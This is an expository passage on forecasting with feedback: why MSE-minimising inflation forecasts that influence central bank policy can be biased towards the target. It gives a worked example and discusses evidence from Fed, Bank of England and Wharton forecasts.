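A central bank that receives a forecast of high inflation may raise interest rates and so reduce inflation. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) shows that in such cases the forecast with the lowest MSE can be biased, even when the forecaster knows the relevant probabilities and cares equally about errors in both directions.

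Let θ be the average outcome if the policymaker does nothing, and T the policymaker's target. The forecaster knows θ, but the policymaker sees only the forecast F. In the simplest version, the policymaker responds to the gap between the forecast and the target, so the outcome is

Y = θ + x(T − F) + ε,

where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², and x is the strength of the response. The policymaker knows x, but the forecaster knows only its mean μ and variance τ². For a given θ,

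MSE = [F − θ − μ(T − F)]² + τ²(T − F)² + σ².

The first term is the squared bias. The second is the variance that comes from not knowing how strongly the policymaker will respond. Forecasters ordinarily can't affect the variance of the outcome, but here a forecast further from the target provokes a larger response, which is harder to predict. Moving the forecast towards the target therefore reduces the variance but introduces some bias.

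Differentiating with respect to F and setting the result to zero gives the best forecast,

F = [(1 + μ)θ + (τ² + μ(1 + μ))T] / [τ² + (1 + μ)²],

and its bias is

(T − θ) × τ²/[τ² + (1 + μ)²].

Suppose the target is 2% and inflation would average 5% without any action. The policymaker is equally likely to do nothing (x = 0) or to offset the whole gap between the forecast and the target (x = 1), so μ = 0.5 and τ² = 0.25. The unbiased forecast is 4%. Without noise, inflation is then 5% or 3%, and the error is −1 or +1. The mean error is 0 and the MSE is 1.

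The formula instead gives a forecast of 3.8. Inflation is then 5 or 3.2, so the error is −1.2 or +0.6. The mean error is −0.3, but the MSE is only (1.44 + 0.36)/2 = 0.9. If inflation would average −1% without action, the best forecast is 0.3 too high on average. The forecasts are biased towards the target from both sides, like many of the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts.

The bias requires both feedback and uncertainty. If the forecaster knows x, the best forecast allows for the response exactly and is unbiased. If the policymaker ignores the forecast, the uncertainty makes the errors larger, but the forecaster can't reduce that uncertainty, so the conditional mean is again best.

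A policymaker who knows that the forecasts lean towards the target can work out θ from them. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that the forecaster still has a reason to bias the forecast in this case. If τ² is at most 0.25, the forecasts and the policymaker's interpretation of them can settle into a consistent pattern, with a bias of

(T − θ) × [1 − √(1 − 4τ²)]/2.

The Mincer–Zarnowitz slope can take almost any value. When τ² = 0.09, the bias is a tenth of the gap between the target and θ, and the slope is 1.25 if the policymaker offsets half of that gap on average, 0 if all of it, and −1 if 95%. A forecaster who is minimising MSE can produce the negative slope, so it is not evidence of incompetence.

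Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare the model with the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts four quarters ahead. Over ten-year windows ending between 1980 and 2019, the forecasts were biased for long periods, but the direction of the bias changed. The Mincer–Zarnowitz slope was close to 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, fell well below zero in the mid-2000s and was later indistinguishable from zero. The model can produce such patterns, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that it is the only explanation. Because μ and τ² can change freely over time, the model is open to the same complaint as a flexible loss function.

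The model also assumes that the forecaster wants the smallest squared error, even if that means adjusting the forecast to influence policy. A central bank's staff may care more about giving the policymaker good advice. Independent evidence of uncertainty about policy would help to test the explanation. If the explanation is right, the bias should be larger when the staff are less sure how the bank will react, and absent at horizons too short for interest rates to have an effect.

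Central bank forecasts can also miss because many of them assume a particular path for interest rates. Coroneo notes that the Bank of England uses the path that financial markets expect. In 2010 and 2011 the markets expected a rise in interest rates that didn't come, and in recent years they have repeatedly expected looser policy than the Bank adopted. A forecast based on the wrong path can be biased even if the staff understand the economy perfectly. Anyone judging the forecasts should therefore compare their errors with the gap between the assumed and actual interest rates.

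### What a fair judge should ask for

Before calling a biased forecaster irrational, an evaluator should find out what the forecaster was trying to report and what the consequences were of forecasting too high or too low. A contract, a record of inventory costs or a bonus scheme is better evidence of those consequences than a loss function estimated from the forecast errors. The test should match the quantity and the version of the data that the forecaster was trying to predict, and the forecasts tested should cover several separate episodes. If a forecast guides policy, the evaluator also needs to know what policy path it assumed and how the policymaker used it.

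The most convincing evidence would be a better forecast that the forecaster could have made at the time. Webb tried to produce such forecasts by correcting the inflation forecasts of Wharton Econometrics, a commercial forecasting firm. Taken together, Wharton's forecasts from 1970 to early 1984 failed the test for bias. Webb used the first 25 to estimate a Mincer–Zarnowitz correction, applied it to the next forecast, and repeated this each quarter with one more observation. The 32 corrected forecasts had a slightly higher root MSE than Wharton's published ones, so this correction would not have helped Wharton at the time, even though the bias was clear in hindsight. Webb cautions that the result from a single small sample may be a fluke, and adds that researchers who report bias rarely run this check.

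By this standard, the case against the forecasters of the 1970s is incomplete. Many of them made inflation errors that were related to earlier errors they could already see, and that does count against them. But Zarnowitz did not test whether using that pattern would have improved their next forecasts, and using a pattern that comes mostly from one long rise in inflation might not have helped.
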